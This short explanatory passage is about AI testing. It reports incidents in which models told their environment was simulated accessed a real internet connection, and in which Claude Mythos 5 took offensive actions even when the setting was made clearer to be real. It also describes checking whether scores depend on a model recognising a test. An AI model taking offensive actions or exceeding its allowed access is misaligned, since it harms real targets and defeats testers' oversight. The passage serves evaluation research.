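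Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, testers had told the models that their environment was simulated and had no internet access, but it was connected. Anthropic suspects that the models then interpreted signs of the real internet to fit what they had been told. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the environment is connected by mistake.

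Anthropic also tested how much the mistaken belief mattered by altering the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief alone can't explain what it did. Capability testers could similarly give a model two versions of a task that differ only in how artificial they look. If the model does equally well on both, its score probably doesn't depend on whether it recognises the test.
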